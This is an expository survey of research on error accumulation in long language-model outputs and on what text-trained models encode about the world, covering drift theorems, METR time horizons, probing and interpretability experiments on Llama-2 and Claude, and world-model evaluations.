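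Human writers can continue the same text in different ways. For such random experts, the guarantee improves more slowly with data, but it still doesn't depend on length if the total score has a fixed range. For example, if each text gets a score from 0 to 1 for coherence or correctness, the model's average score is at most D below the average for real text.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using tasks of different lengths. The learners did no worse on longer tasks, and on the game they did slightly better. Length also had little effect on performance in simplified experiments with transformers that generate text, though Foster and colleagues call these results more nuanced.

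This refutes the claim that drift follows from next-token prediction alone, but it doesn't show that any existing language model avoids drift. If GPT-3's 175 billion weights have 16 bits each, the formula requires about 400 trillion training documents to bring D² down to 0.01, more than exist. Neural networks usually learn from far less data than this kind of counting suggests, but the theorem doesn't explain why. The guarantee is also relative to the training text, including its mistakes.

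The distance can also mislead in the other direction. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the ratio between two probabilities for a long sequence tends to shrink because the sequence contains many variables. A model that writes "big" slightly too often and "large" slightly too rarely will be easy to tell from human writers after enough pages, even if nothing it writes is false or incoherent.

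### When no available predictor is right

The guarantee assumes that the true distribution is among the candidates, but no model of practical size is likely to represent everything that affects what people write on the internet. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies what happens when every candidate is at least slightly wrong.

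Suppose, for example, that out of every 10,000 documents, 9,999 are entirely in English and one is entirely in French, and that each document has 10,000 tokens. If the predictor can't look back at earlier tokens, it can only learn how often to write a French one. It minimizes log loss by making each token French with probability 1 in 10,000. The probability that a generated document is purely English is then 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.37. Almost all of the other 63% mix the two languages, which no training document does.

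A predictor that wrote a French word only once in a million tokens would produce mixed documents just 1% of the time. Training doesn't produce this predictor because it gives the French documents such low probabilities that its average log loss is higher. A transformer that can look back avoids the problem by identifying the document's language and continuing in it. LeCun's formula, which is exact for the forgetful predictor, does not describe the transformer.

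Rohatgi and colleagues prove the general version. There are cases where the best candidate is within ε² of the truth, yet training with log loss selects one for which

D²(model, truth) ≥ c × min(1, ε²H)

where H is the length and c is a constant. So the error can grow in proportion to length even with unlimited data. Whether that matters depends on ε², which nobody knows for a real language model. If ε² is one in a billion, 10,000 tokens raise it to only about one in 100,000. If it is one in 10,000, the guarantee is worthless at the same length.

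They then asked whether a better training method could avoid this growth. They look for a method that guarantees

D²(model, truth) ≤ C × ε² + a term that vanishes with more data

and want C to be as small as possible. There is a method for which C is a constant that doesn't depend on length, so the training data do contain enough information to avoid the growth. But the method requires an optimization that is too hard to carry out for models of practical size. Ordinary log loss can do arbitrarily badly in the worst case. With some modifications, C is roughly proportional to H, and Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no objective made by adding up a separate penalty for each token can do better than that. They call this the next-token prediction barrier.

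They also examined simplified predictors that compute each token's probability from a fixed list of features. Even for these predictors, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no fast algorithm can make C grow much more slowly than H. Fast algorithms can still make modest gains. When the vocabulary has only two tokens, an algorithm can reduce C to about H/K for any fixed K, but it needs more computation as K increases.

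This is the best theoretical support for the worry about drift, though it differs from LeCun's argument. The problem comes from what the model can't represent and how training compensates, not from generating one token at a time. The barrier is also a worst-case result, which shows that bad examples exist but not that English is one of them. It applies to training that tries to match a body of text by summing a penalty for each token. Reinforcement learning that scores a whole answer has a different aim, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

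### Text that passes a bounded test

We may not need a guarantee that covers every conceivable difference between a model's text and real text. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Xinyuan Cao and Santosh Vempala ask only that no test of limited size can tell the two apart. The test takes a real text up to some point, followed by k more tokens, and classifies those tokens as real or generated by the model. A test could check grammar, for example, or whether a line of arithmetic is correct.

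The proof turns any successful test into a way of improving the model:

1. Suppose a test flags the model's continuations more often than real ones, by a margin α.
2. Lower the probability of every continuation that the test flags, and rescale the rest so that the probabilities still add up to one.
3. The new model's average log loss is lower by at least α²/4k per token.
4. A slightly larger network can carry out this correction, because it has room for both the old model and the test.
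5. So if training a slightly larger network hardly lowers the loss, no such test exists.

Cao and Vempala show that training networks of two sizes is enough to find, with probability at least 0.9, a model that passes the test, even if nobody knows what the test is. The required model size depends on k, the size of the tests and the margin, but not on the document's length. Unlike Foster and colleagues, they don't have to assume that the true distribution is among the candidates.

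The guarantee is hard to apply in practice. To rule out tests over 100 tokens with a margin of 1%, a larger network must improve the loss by less than 0.00000025 per token. Training must also find the best network of each size, which real training doesn't guarantee. The proof covers recurrent networks but not transformers. The model's running time may also grow faster than exponentially with k. Some of this slowdown may be unavoidable, because nobody knows a fast way to find the prime factors of a large number, even though a short program can check them.

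The most important limit for the question of drift is that every test starts from a real text. Cao and Vempala present their theorem as an answer to accumulated error, but it answers the problem only within the window of k tokens. After that, the model is continuing its own words, and the theorem doesn't guarantee what follows.

### An assumed limit on reasoning

Others have tried to prove that drift is unavoidable. Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, defines a model's decision advantage ρ as the probability that the right conclusion is true, given the model's internal state, minus the probability that it is false. Liao's Theorem A is that, over L steps of uninterrupted reasoning,

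ρ(L) < ρ₀ × e^(−γL), with γ = −ln η

In this formula, e is the base of natural logarithms, not an error rate. η describes how much each step shrinks the difference between a model that is on the right track and one that isn't. If η = 0.99, for example, a difference that starts at 0.9 falls below 0.1 after about 219 steps.

The exponential decay follows directly from the assumption. If each step keeps at most 99% of the difference, 219 steps keep at most 0.99²¹⁹ of it. Liao acknowledges that the condition η < 1 is an idealization "not derived here." Language models might not satisfy it, because a transformer can look back at what it has written. If it writes "the total is 42" and copies the number correctly whenever it needs it, the information doesn't fade while the line stays in the context window. Real models sometimes misread what they have written, and finding out how often requires measurement.

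Liao's experiments don't provide that measurement. In one, an agent has to perform an exact sequence of actions with no feedback. The baseline agent guesses at random, so its success rate falls exponentially by construction. Another simulates a walker on a line, with random backward steps that Liao builds in. Only one experiment uses real language models, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o, which play a text adventure. Agents that periodically reset and avoided repeating moves explored more rooms than agents that didn't. But the setup stores the model's reply for each room and set of available actions, then reuses it when the agent returns. This makes it easy for the baseline agent to walk in circles, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a model reasons when it can see where it has been.

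The advice to break long reasoning into segments and check the result of each is sensible even without the theorem. Segmenting and checking play the same role in Liao's model as repair does in Miranda's.

### Does discreteness keep meaning stable?

Digital circuits keep small voltage errors from accumulating by reading each voltage as a 0 or a 1 and passing on a clean signal. A language model's tokens are also discrete, but Li (2026) argues in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* that this isn't enough to prevent drift, because small changes in discrete symbols can still "propagate and destroy meaning". For example, dropping the token "not" from "the patient is not allergic to penicillin" reverses the meaning of the sentence, even though every other token is intact.

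Li claims only that discreteness does not guarantee stability. This is right, though the paper offers no proof or measurement, and it matches Turing's distinction between a machine that malfunctions and one that works perfectly but types something false. Li adds that stable meaning needs states that correct themselves after a disturbance, and counts natural language among the systems that have them. So the passage describes what a stable system would need, but gives no evidence that language models lack it.

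Discreteness does make errors easier to correct. Suppose a system carries out every step three times and takes the majority result. If each attempt fails with probability 0.001 and the failures are independent, the majority is wrong with probability of about 0.000003. The chance of completing 10,000 steps without an error rises from 0.00005 to 0.97. The weak point is the assumption of independence, as it was with majority voting over chains of reasoning, because three copies of a model that has learned something false will produce the same wrong step.

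### Long sums and a model's own mistakes

The theorems do not show how a real model's error rate changes as it works. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured this with a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. At every turn it gets some of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. Each turn is as easy as the last, so any decline in accuracy must come from the length of the task.

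Accuracy per step did decline as the task went on. Larger models kept going for many more turns than smaller ones, even when both were almost perfect on a single turn. LeCun's algebra also predicts this difference. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, while one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693. An improvement that looks negligible on a short test therefore makes the model useful for tasks ten times as long.

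To find out why accuracy declined, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history the model saw, keeping its length the same but varying how many of the earlier answers were wrong. Models made more mistakes when the history contained more mistakes, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Length was therefore only part of the problem. Self-conditioning makes sense for a system trained on next-token prediction, since a document full of bad arithmetic probably continues with more of it.

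This is direct evidence of drift, and it contradicts the assumption that errors are independent in a way that supports the critics. Larger models drifted too, but models trained through reinforcement learning to reason before answering mostly didn't. They also completed far longer tasks in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues report more than 1,000 steps for GPT-5 and 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. These models still write one token at a time, so writing that way doesn't make drift unavoidable. The result only concerns arithmetic, and a model might still change in other ways during a long conversation, such as in the character it presents.

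### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Its researchers give agents tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and fit a curve that relates the chance of success to task length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
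|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | METR tested an early version in March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first three values come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few long tasks. So the last row shows that the model exceeds what METR can measure well, but not by how much.

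A 12-hour horizon at even odds of success is about 200 times as long as GPT-4's. If failures occur at a constant rate, that rate has fallen about 200-fold in three years. This is consistent with LeCun's formula, which only requires the error rate to stay above zero. But "doomed" is a poor summary, because the formula doesn't limit how long a useful output can be unless we know how low the error rate can go. METR's agents also run programs, read error messages and try again, so their results are evidence about systems built around language models. They can't show how far a model would get if it had to write everything in one pass without checking.

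### Do failures strike at a constant rate?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a version of LeCun's formula for such agents in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent may have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is then

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

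The model predicts that the 80% horizon will always be about a third of the 50% horizon, because the chance of success is 80% when t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h.

Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, fits METR's original estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 badly. Before the January revision, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. Ord's model predicts a ratio of 0.32, which would make the 80% horizon 93 minutes. METR's 50% estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, but even the bottom of that range gives a prediction of 35 minutes. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, whose general shape METR chose in advance, so a firmer test would compare Ord's curve with the results on individual tasks.

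Claude Opus 4.5 fails more often on short tasks than Ord's model predicts from its 50% horizon, and its success then falls more slowly as tasks get longer. One explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail after the early part of a task. The same pattern can also appear when the failure rate is constant within each task but differs between tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks and 10 hours on the other half, perhaps because it knows one programming language better than another. Its overall 50% horizon is 2 hours 36 minutes and its 80% horizon is 38 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. A larger gap between the two half-lives lowers the ratio further.

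METR's long tasks also differ from its short ones in more than length, so its results can't separate these explanations. Separating them requires a task whose steps are all alike, such as the one Sinha and colleagues built. On that task, the failure rate rose with length in models that answered directly, and reasoning before each answer removed most of the effect of earlier mistakes.

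## From 2023: what models trained on ordinary text encode about the world

Researchers could check Othello-GPT's internal board because the list of moves determines where every disc is. Most subjects that people write about have no comparable set of correct answers. To test what a model trained on ordinary text learns about the world, researchers have used some of the few that do, including how similar two colours look, where a city lies and when a song came out.

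### Colours and directions

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared language models' vectors for colour words with CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. The models were BERT and two of its relatives, trained only on text to fill in missing words or spot replaced ones, not to predict the next word.

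If orange looks more like red than like blue, the vector for "orange" should be closer to "red" than to "blue". Across 18 common colour words, about 63% of such comparisons came out the same way in BERT's best layer as in the colour space, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers also fitted a linear map from the word vectors to the colour coordinates. The share of variation it explained was about 0.75 higher than when they shuffled the colours.

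Text clearly carries some information about how colours look, so relations among words do reflect relations among things, as one reply to the grounding claim says. But much simpler methods recovered this information too. Counts of the words within three places of a colour term scored 0.71 on the linear test. An older method called fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.72, and on the comparison test it did slightly better than BERT's average layer.

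Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, asked whether a model could connect such relations to something other than words. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 small grids of 0s, each containing a single 1. They might label some grids "north" and "east", then ask for the label of a grid whose 1 lay to the south. For colours, they paired names with numerical codes, such as (255, 0, 0) for red. They gave the models the main colours and shades of red, then asked about a shade of blue.

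GPT-3 could have answered from memory, because the web has many tables of colour codes. Patel and Pavlick therefore rotated the colour space, so that each name had the wrong code but kept its relations to the other names. They did the same with compass directions. Someone told that east is now called "north" can work out that south is called "east", and a model that relies on relations should do as well with the rotated names as with the original ones. As a further control, they assigned the names at random, which destroys the relations.

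| GPT-3's first answer, for words missing from the prompt | True labels | Rotated labels | Random labels | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | about 0% |

For the first row, the researchers swapped opposite words instead of rotating the labels. GPT-3 did almost as well with rotated labels as with true ones, so memorization doesn't explain its success. It was still wrong most of the time, and the GPT-2 models scored close to chance on directions.

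The control also illustrates the main difficulty with conceptual role theory. GPT-3 could fit its relations among colour words to the true codes or to rotated ones, so the relations alone don't determine which colour "red" refers to; the examples in the prompt determined that. Piantadosi and Hill can take the result as evidence that a text-only model has much of the structure of our colour concepts, while Harnad can say that the model still lacked a link to actual colours.

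### Coordinates and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract "an actual map of the world" from Llama-2, Meta's family of open-weight models, using the versions without post-training. They ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through the models and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They then trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from those activations, and tested the probes on names not used to train them. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and used similar probes to date historical figures' deaths, works of entertainment and newspaper headlines.

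For the largest model, linear probes explained 91% of the variation in the locations of places around the world, and nonlinear probes did hardly any better. Accuracy improved through the first half of the model's layers and was higher for larger models. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made little difference, which suggests that the model computes a place's approximate location even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. But putting ten random tokens before the name made the probes noticeably less accurate, so this representation is not fully stable when the context changes.

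A probe can produce a rough map of the world even if the model doesn't encode where countries are. Suppose the model encodes only which country each town is in, using a yes-or-no marker for each country. The probe could learn from its training labels that the marker for France corresponds to 46 degrees north and the marker for Kenya to the equator, and then place every town at the centre of its country.

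To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe, then used the probe to predict the locations of that country's towns. They did the same with states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years. For each name, they measured the error as the share of all names whose predictions were closer to the right answer than that name's own prediction, so a random probe would score 50%.

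| Largest Llama-2 model | Variation explained | Error with the region or period included | Error with it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 91% | 7.1% | 16.4% |
| US places | 86% | 12.1% | 18.8% |
| New York City places | 36% | 26.2% | 43.3% |
| Historical figures | 84% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Songs, films and books | 89% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Headlines | 75% | 18.2% | 20.0% |

The probe placed countries left out of its training in roughly the right direction from the rest of the map, but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents location itself, and acknowledge that markers for regions of several sizes could produce the same result. For example, a marker for Western Europe would help a probe place French towns even if it had not been trained on any. The probe did much better on dates, though a missing decade is easy to fill in from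 the years on either side.

The map may also depend less on the model's abilities than it seems to. *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations* (2022), a psychology paper, reports that simple associative learning, without spatial reasoning, can recover large-scale geographical maps from language. It also traces particular distortions in people's judgements to patterns in language. As with colours, the information is in the text, and Llama-2 extracts it for tens of thousands of places.

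A model may encode dates along a curve rather than a straight line. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used the same data on works and their release dates, and fitted several functions of the date at once to the activations of the smallest Llama-2 model. Together, these functions trace a curve somewhat like the one Claude uses for its position in a line of text.

These readings don't show that the model uses the map, so Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. They gave the smallest model prompts in which a song, film or book "was written in 19", then fixed one "time neuron" at different values. Changing that one neuron changed the predicted decade for all three works.

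They also switched off four neurons, one at a time, to see which words became hardest to predict. Without one of the "space neurons", the log loss on "Europe" rose by 1.97 in a sentence about Mount Etna being one of Europe's tallest active volcanoes, so the word became about seven times less probable. The "time neurons" mostly affected the titles of songs and albums, so they don't simply control which date the model predicts. These examples are the contexts with the largest effects, so they don't show how often the model relies on the neurons. The researchers didn't move a city on the internal map and check whether the model changed its answers about the city's neighbours, which would be the equivalent of flipping a disc in Othello.

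### Recall and rhyme in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) made edits of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that the public was using. They first trained a second network to imitate parts of Claude. This network used 30 million "features", which often correspond to a recognizable concept, and the researchers traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt. Because the imitation could be wrong, they then tested its predictions by editing Claude itself.

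In one test, researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude answered "Austin", which it could have memorized. The tracing suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". In answering "Austin", Claude also used a more direct route from Dallas that skipped the Texas step.

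The same team studied how Claude writes rhymes. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, so it did not wait until the last word to look for a rhyme. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the likely final word, but only when the edit was made at the line break.

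The path-star experiments showed that next-token training can fail to teach a model to look ahead. Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes, which shows that a model can look ahead even though it writes one token at a time. The rhymes don't show which part of its training was responsible. The model had been through post-training, so the planning could have come from there, but pretraining also favors planning because guessing the rhyme early makes a poem easier to predict.

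Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They found planned words in about half of the poems. In the rest, either Claude didn't plan or the imitation had no feature for the planned word. The tracing also took the model's attention patterns as given, and a later post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread tried to explain them.

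### Swapping an unspoken word

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a different way to find intermediate steps. The researchers looked for a direction in the model's activations for each word the model might go on to say.

1. They made small changes to the activations at one layer and measured the effects on the last layer, at the same position and all later ones.
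2. They averaged these effects over 1,000 pieces of text, which leaves a table of numbers, J. The averaging removes whatever is peculiar to one context.
3. They used J to score every token in the vocabulary for a new activation vector, h:

scores = softmax(W × norm(J h))

Here W is the table the model uses to turn its last vector into scores, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A high score for "spider" means that an activation like this tends to make the model output "spider", now or later. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens. They use the term "J-space component" for the part of an activation that a few of these word directions can account for.

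Researchers gave Claude a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Claude answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and changed nothing else, Claude answered "6".

Across 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animal took effect earlier in the model than swapping the number, as it should if the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number. If the direction for "ant" already contained some of "6", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

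The researchers also repeated the rhyme experiment. The lens already showed "fight" at the start of a line that Claude ended with "coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light" in the activations at every position, Claude wrote "morning light" instead, so the planned ending also influenced the word before it.

A single swap can affect many kinds of answer. Replacing "France" with "China" made Claude give China's capital, language and continent when the prompts asked about France's. But across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps like this worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens's directions for them may be wrong.

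The J-space component never made up more than 10% of the variation in activations, but it had a large effect on the answers in these tasks. When the researchers built a separate representation of each middle step and swapped only its J-space part, the answer changed in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when they also stopped the change from re-entering the J-space.

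Other tasks hardly used it. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". Claude then answered French when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Swapping the length of a line changed the length Claude reported from 46 characters to 65, but didn't change where it broke the next line.

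The passage affected Claude's behaviour by at least two routes, which gave conflicting results only after the edit, so the experiment isn't an example of an unstable model. But it does show that a representation can guide what a model reports about a text without guiding how it continues that text. Consistent answers to questions are therefore limited evidence about the rest of a model's behaviour.

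The figures from these studies measure different things, and none of them is a share of behaviour explained. The 91% for Llama-2 is a share of geographical variation, the quarter for Claude 3.5 Haiku is a share of prompts, and the 70% for the newer models is the share of swaps that succeeded on questions that need a middle step. Nobody has estimated how much of a model's ordinary behaviour any of these methods accounts for.

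### From a map to reference

Coelho Mollo and Millière's first condition for representation is carrying information, which Llama-2's map does for many places. Their second is that the system uses this information, and the edits to Claude are good evidence that Claude does, at least for facts such as which state Dallas is in.

The Mount Etna experiment is relevant to the third condition, which is about what training preserved the state to do. Switching off a neuron made the model worse at predicting the right word, so the neuron was lowering the log loss, and training preserves what lowers the loss. It is still unclear whether the neuron's function is to track where Etna is or what people write about it, because none of the experiments used a place whose location most writers get wrong.

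The swaps are a stronger objection to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who deny that a language model has anything like the concept that leads a speaker to say "bat". Claude has a state that the word "spider" describes well, and that state leads to "8". They could answer that the state is only about tokens, because the researchers defined it by its tendency to produce the token "spider". But in one experiment, the prompt asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and the lens found the English word "big". Swapping the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". A tendency to produce an English token would not explain why the model wrote the matching Chinese one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still say that the state only links tokens across languages, but they would need to explain what a human concept has that this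 state lacks.

Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that models can refer needs almost none of this evidence. In their example, a student named Luke refers to Peano while knowing next to nothing true about him, and a model could refer to Paris in the same way without encoding where it is. Finding better maps inside a model would help their case only if the maps showed that the model had the minimal intention to use a name as others do. Harnad would accept every result in these studies but deny that any of them amounts to grounding, because people who already know what the words mean supplied both the probes' labels and the names of Claude's features.

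### What text leaves out

Harnad's view suggests that text-only models should do worst where people rely most on their bodies. Qihui Xu and colleagues tested something close to this in a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which compared how people and language models rated about 4,400 words. The ratings covered non-sensory qualities, such as how pleasant a word is, sensory ones, such as how strongly people experience the thing through sight or smell, and motor ones, such as how much they use their hands or legs with it. The models agreed with people most on the non-sensory ratings, less on the sensory ones and least on the motor ones. Models also trained on images were closer to people on the visual ratings.

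So text seems to convey some parts of experience better than others, and images restore some of what is missing. One likely reason is that people often mention what things look like but rarely describe which muscles they use. The study supports Harnad's claim that the senses add something, but it doesn't show that words learned without them refer to nothing. Someone who has never smelled a durian may rate its smell inaccurately and still be talking about durians. Conversely, a model could learn from enough descriptions to rate smells as people do without being able to smell.

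In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues compared four families of language models with three kinds of vision model. They found that language models partly converge on the same arrangement of concepts as vision models, so things with similar vectors in one tend to have similar vectors in the other. The match depended on how common a word is, how many meanings it has and how much it varies. Søgaard uses this kind of evidence for "weak" reference, which links words only to another representation of the world.

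### LeCun's alternative

Yann LeCun concludes from what text leaves out that scaling up language models will not produce human-level AI, and that machines should learn how the world works by watching it and acting in it. He has since left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build such systems. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, uses driving to illustrate the appeal of his view. Its author learned to drive in about 50 hours, while a language model trained on every book about driving still can't drive a car.

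LeCun's design is called JEPA, for Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. A video model that predicts every pixel has to spend effort on details such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. JEPA predicts a summary instead. One network, f, turns a piece of video into a vector, and another, g, predicts the vector for a later or missing piece. If x is what the system has seen, y is what comes next and a is the action it takes in between, the penalty is

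‖g(f(x), a) − f(y)‖²

which is the squared distance between the predicted summary and the real one. In a version that only watches, there is no a. A system that has learned to predict the effects of actions can plan by trying several in its internal model and choosing the one that should bring it closest to its goal.

If f gives every video the same vector, the formula's prediction is always perfect but the system has learned nothing, so its designers have to rule this out in some other way. They also can't be sure that f will drop only unimportant details. A leaf's movement is hard to predict and rarely matters, but a child stepping out from behind a parked car is also hard to predict, and f might drop that too.

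Meta's V-JEPA 2 is the best-known result of this approach. According to an article in Transformer, a robot using it could move specific objects on command, even ones it hadn't seen before. That requires some grasp of how objects move that doesn't come from descriptions. But the article adds that planning with such models is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks. It also cites Waymo as a reason to doubt that learning without text is efficient. Waymo's self-driving system learns from driving rather than from books, and has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation.

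JEPA is still trained by prediction, so anyone who argues that a system that only learned to predict can't have a model of the world would have to say the same of LeCun's systems. His case therefore has to rest on what they predict and what they learn from. Theories of reference give some support to the second point. A camera links a system to a cup without anyone having to describe the cup. Watching video provides only that link, but if a robot's failures to grasp the cup also changed the network, the network would get the kind of correction that Harnad, Coelho Mollo and Millière all look for.

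The case is weaker on stability. In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) argue that nothing in next-token training forces a model's internal picture to be causally consistent, while a world model that updates an explicit state can detect when its predictions go wrong. They tested this with a strategy game whose rules they wrote in ordinary language. Agents trained on the game with direct access to its state won about 79% of the time, while language models won 11%. But the language models had neither that training nor that access and had to work from text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of next-token training. The researchers built the game's simulator from its written rules, so in this case text contained a complete description of a small world.

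Alaswad and colleagues also concede that a world model trained only on passive observation may learn spurious correlations. A system that has watched many people open umbrellas just before it rains could predict rain well and still conclude that umbrellas cause it. It would discover the mistake by opening an umbrella itself, but learning by acting is the part of LeCun's programme that has produced the fewest results so far.

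## From 2024: is the learned model of the world coherent?

A language model could store many correct facts about a city without combining them into one map. For example, it might correctly list the legal turns at an intersection for a taxi arriving from the south but not for one arriving from the west. If the stability claim is right, language models are prone to this kind of inconsistency. Since 2024, researchers have looked for it in simple worlds where they can check every answer.

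### Four junctions on a street

Imagine a street with four junctions, A, B, C and D, from west to east. A taxi starts at A and can drive east or west between neighbouring junctions, but it can't leave the street at either end. A predictor sees the turns so far and rates the next one. If it has the map right, it must pass two checks:

- Routes to the same junction must allow the same continuations. "East" and "east, east, west" both end at B, so whatever is legal after one is legal after the other.
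- Some continuation must separate routes to different junctions. "East" ends at B and "east, east" ends at C. The taxi can go east or west from both, so the next turn alone doesn't separate them. But "east, east" is legal from B and runs off the street from C.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, covers any system with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them. If we merge states that allow exactly the same continuations, any two that remain differ in at least one continuation, possibly a long one. A test that checks only one turn at a time can therefore miss serious faults. On a street with 1,000 junctions, a program that always rates east and west as equally likely is wrong only at the two ends, even though it doesn't track the taxi's position.

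Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned the two checks into scores in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every step a probability above a threshold they set at 1%.

The compression score uses pairs of routes that end in the same state. A pair scores 1 if the model accepts the same continuations after both routes, and 0 if it accepts one after the first route but not after the second.

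The distinction scores use pairs of routes that end in different states. A separating continuation is legal from the first state but becomes illegal from the second at its last step, like "east, east" for B and C.

distinction recall = the share of true separating continuations that the model accepts after the first route and rejects after the second

distinction precision = the share of the model's own separating continuations that really do separate the two states

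Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the whole map if it correctly identifies every legal next step in every state. A model that is nearly right about these steps can still be far from recovering the map, as the program on the long street shows.

### A taxi model of Manhattan

The researchers took pickup and drop-off points from New York taxi records and generated routes between them on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives the origin and destination, followed by compass directions such as N or SW, without naming the intersections along the way. The researchers trained transformers on shortest routes, on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and on random walks.

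| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models look excellent on the usual tests, shown in the second and third columns. The first model also found the true shortest route on 97% of new trips. But the new scores were poor, except for the random-walk model's score on telling intersections apart.

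To see what map the random-walk model might be using, Vafa and colleagues had it write directions for 6,400 trips and then drew a map that fitted them. Their method kept to the real streets wherever it could, but the map still had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others like flyovers. As a control, they randomly changed directions in correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors don't explain the model's map.

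They then forced detours by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with the legal turn it rated lowest. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the shortest-route model's share of valid trips fell from 99% to 66%. At 50%, it fell to zero. The random-walk model's share was still 93% at a detour rate of 50%, and 51% at 75%. Two Othello models differed in a similar way. The one trained on computer-generated games did well on the new scores and kept playing after forced moves, while the one trained on championship games failed at once.

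The scores depend on the threshold researchers set for accepting a step. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) calls such thresholds sensitive and proposes a threshold-free test that searches for sequences on which a model breaks the rules.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applied to problems Kepler's ellipses did not cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also learned such a law.

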